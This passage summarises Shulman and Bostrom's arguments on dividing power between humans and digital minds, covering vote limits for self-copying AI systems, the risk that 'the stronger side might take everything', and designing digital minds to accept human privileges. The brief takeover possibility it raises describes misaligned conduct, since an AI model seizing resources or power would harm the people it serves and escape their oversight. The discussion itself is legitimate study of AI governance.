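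Shulman and Bostrom think a good division is easier to describe than to maintain. The stronger side might take everything, and people would need to justify their privileges to minds that may be just as conscious as they are. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rules among humans. If people could copy themselves, we probably wouldn't let a candidate win an election by making a million copies who all voted for him. We might make the copies share his one vote. Limiting the votes of AI systems that can copy themselves needn't be any more unjust than that. Societies also pay to support some groups that are expensive to maintain, including the elderly, the white rhino and the British royal family.

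Engineers could make the arrangement more stable by designing digital minds that want people to keep their privileges. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we would react if somebody proposed shaping human children in the same way. Most people accept that parents try to teach their children what to value, but a child can grow up and reject those values. A designer, however, might make sure that a digital mind never wanted more than its makers chose to give it.
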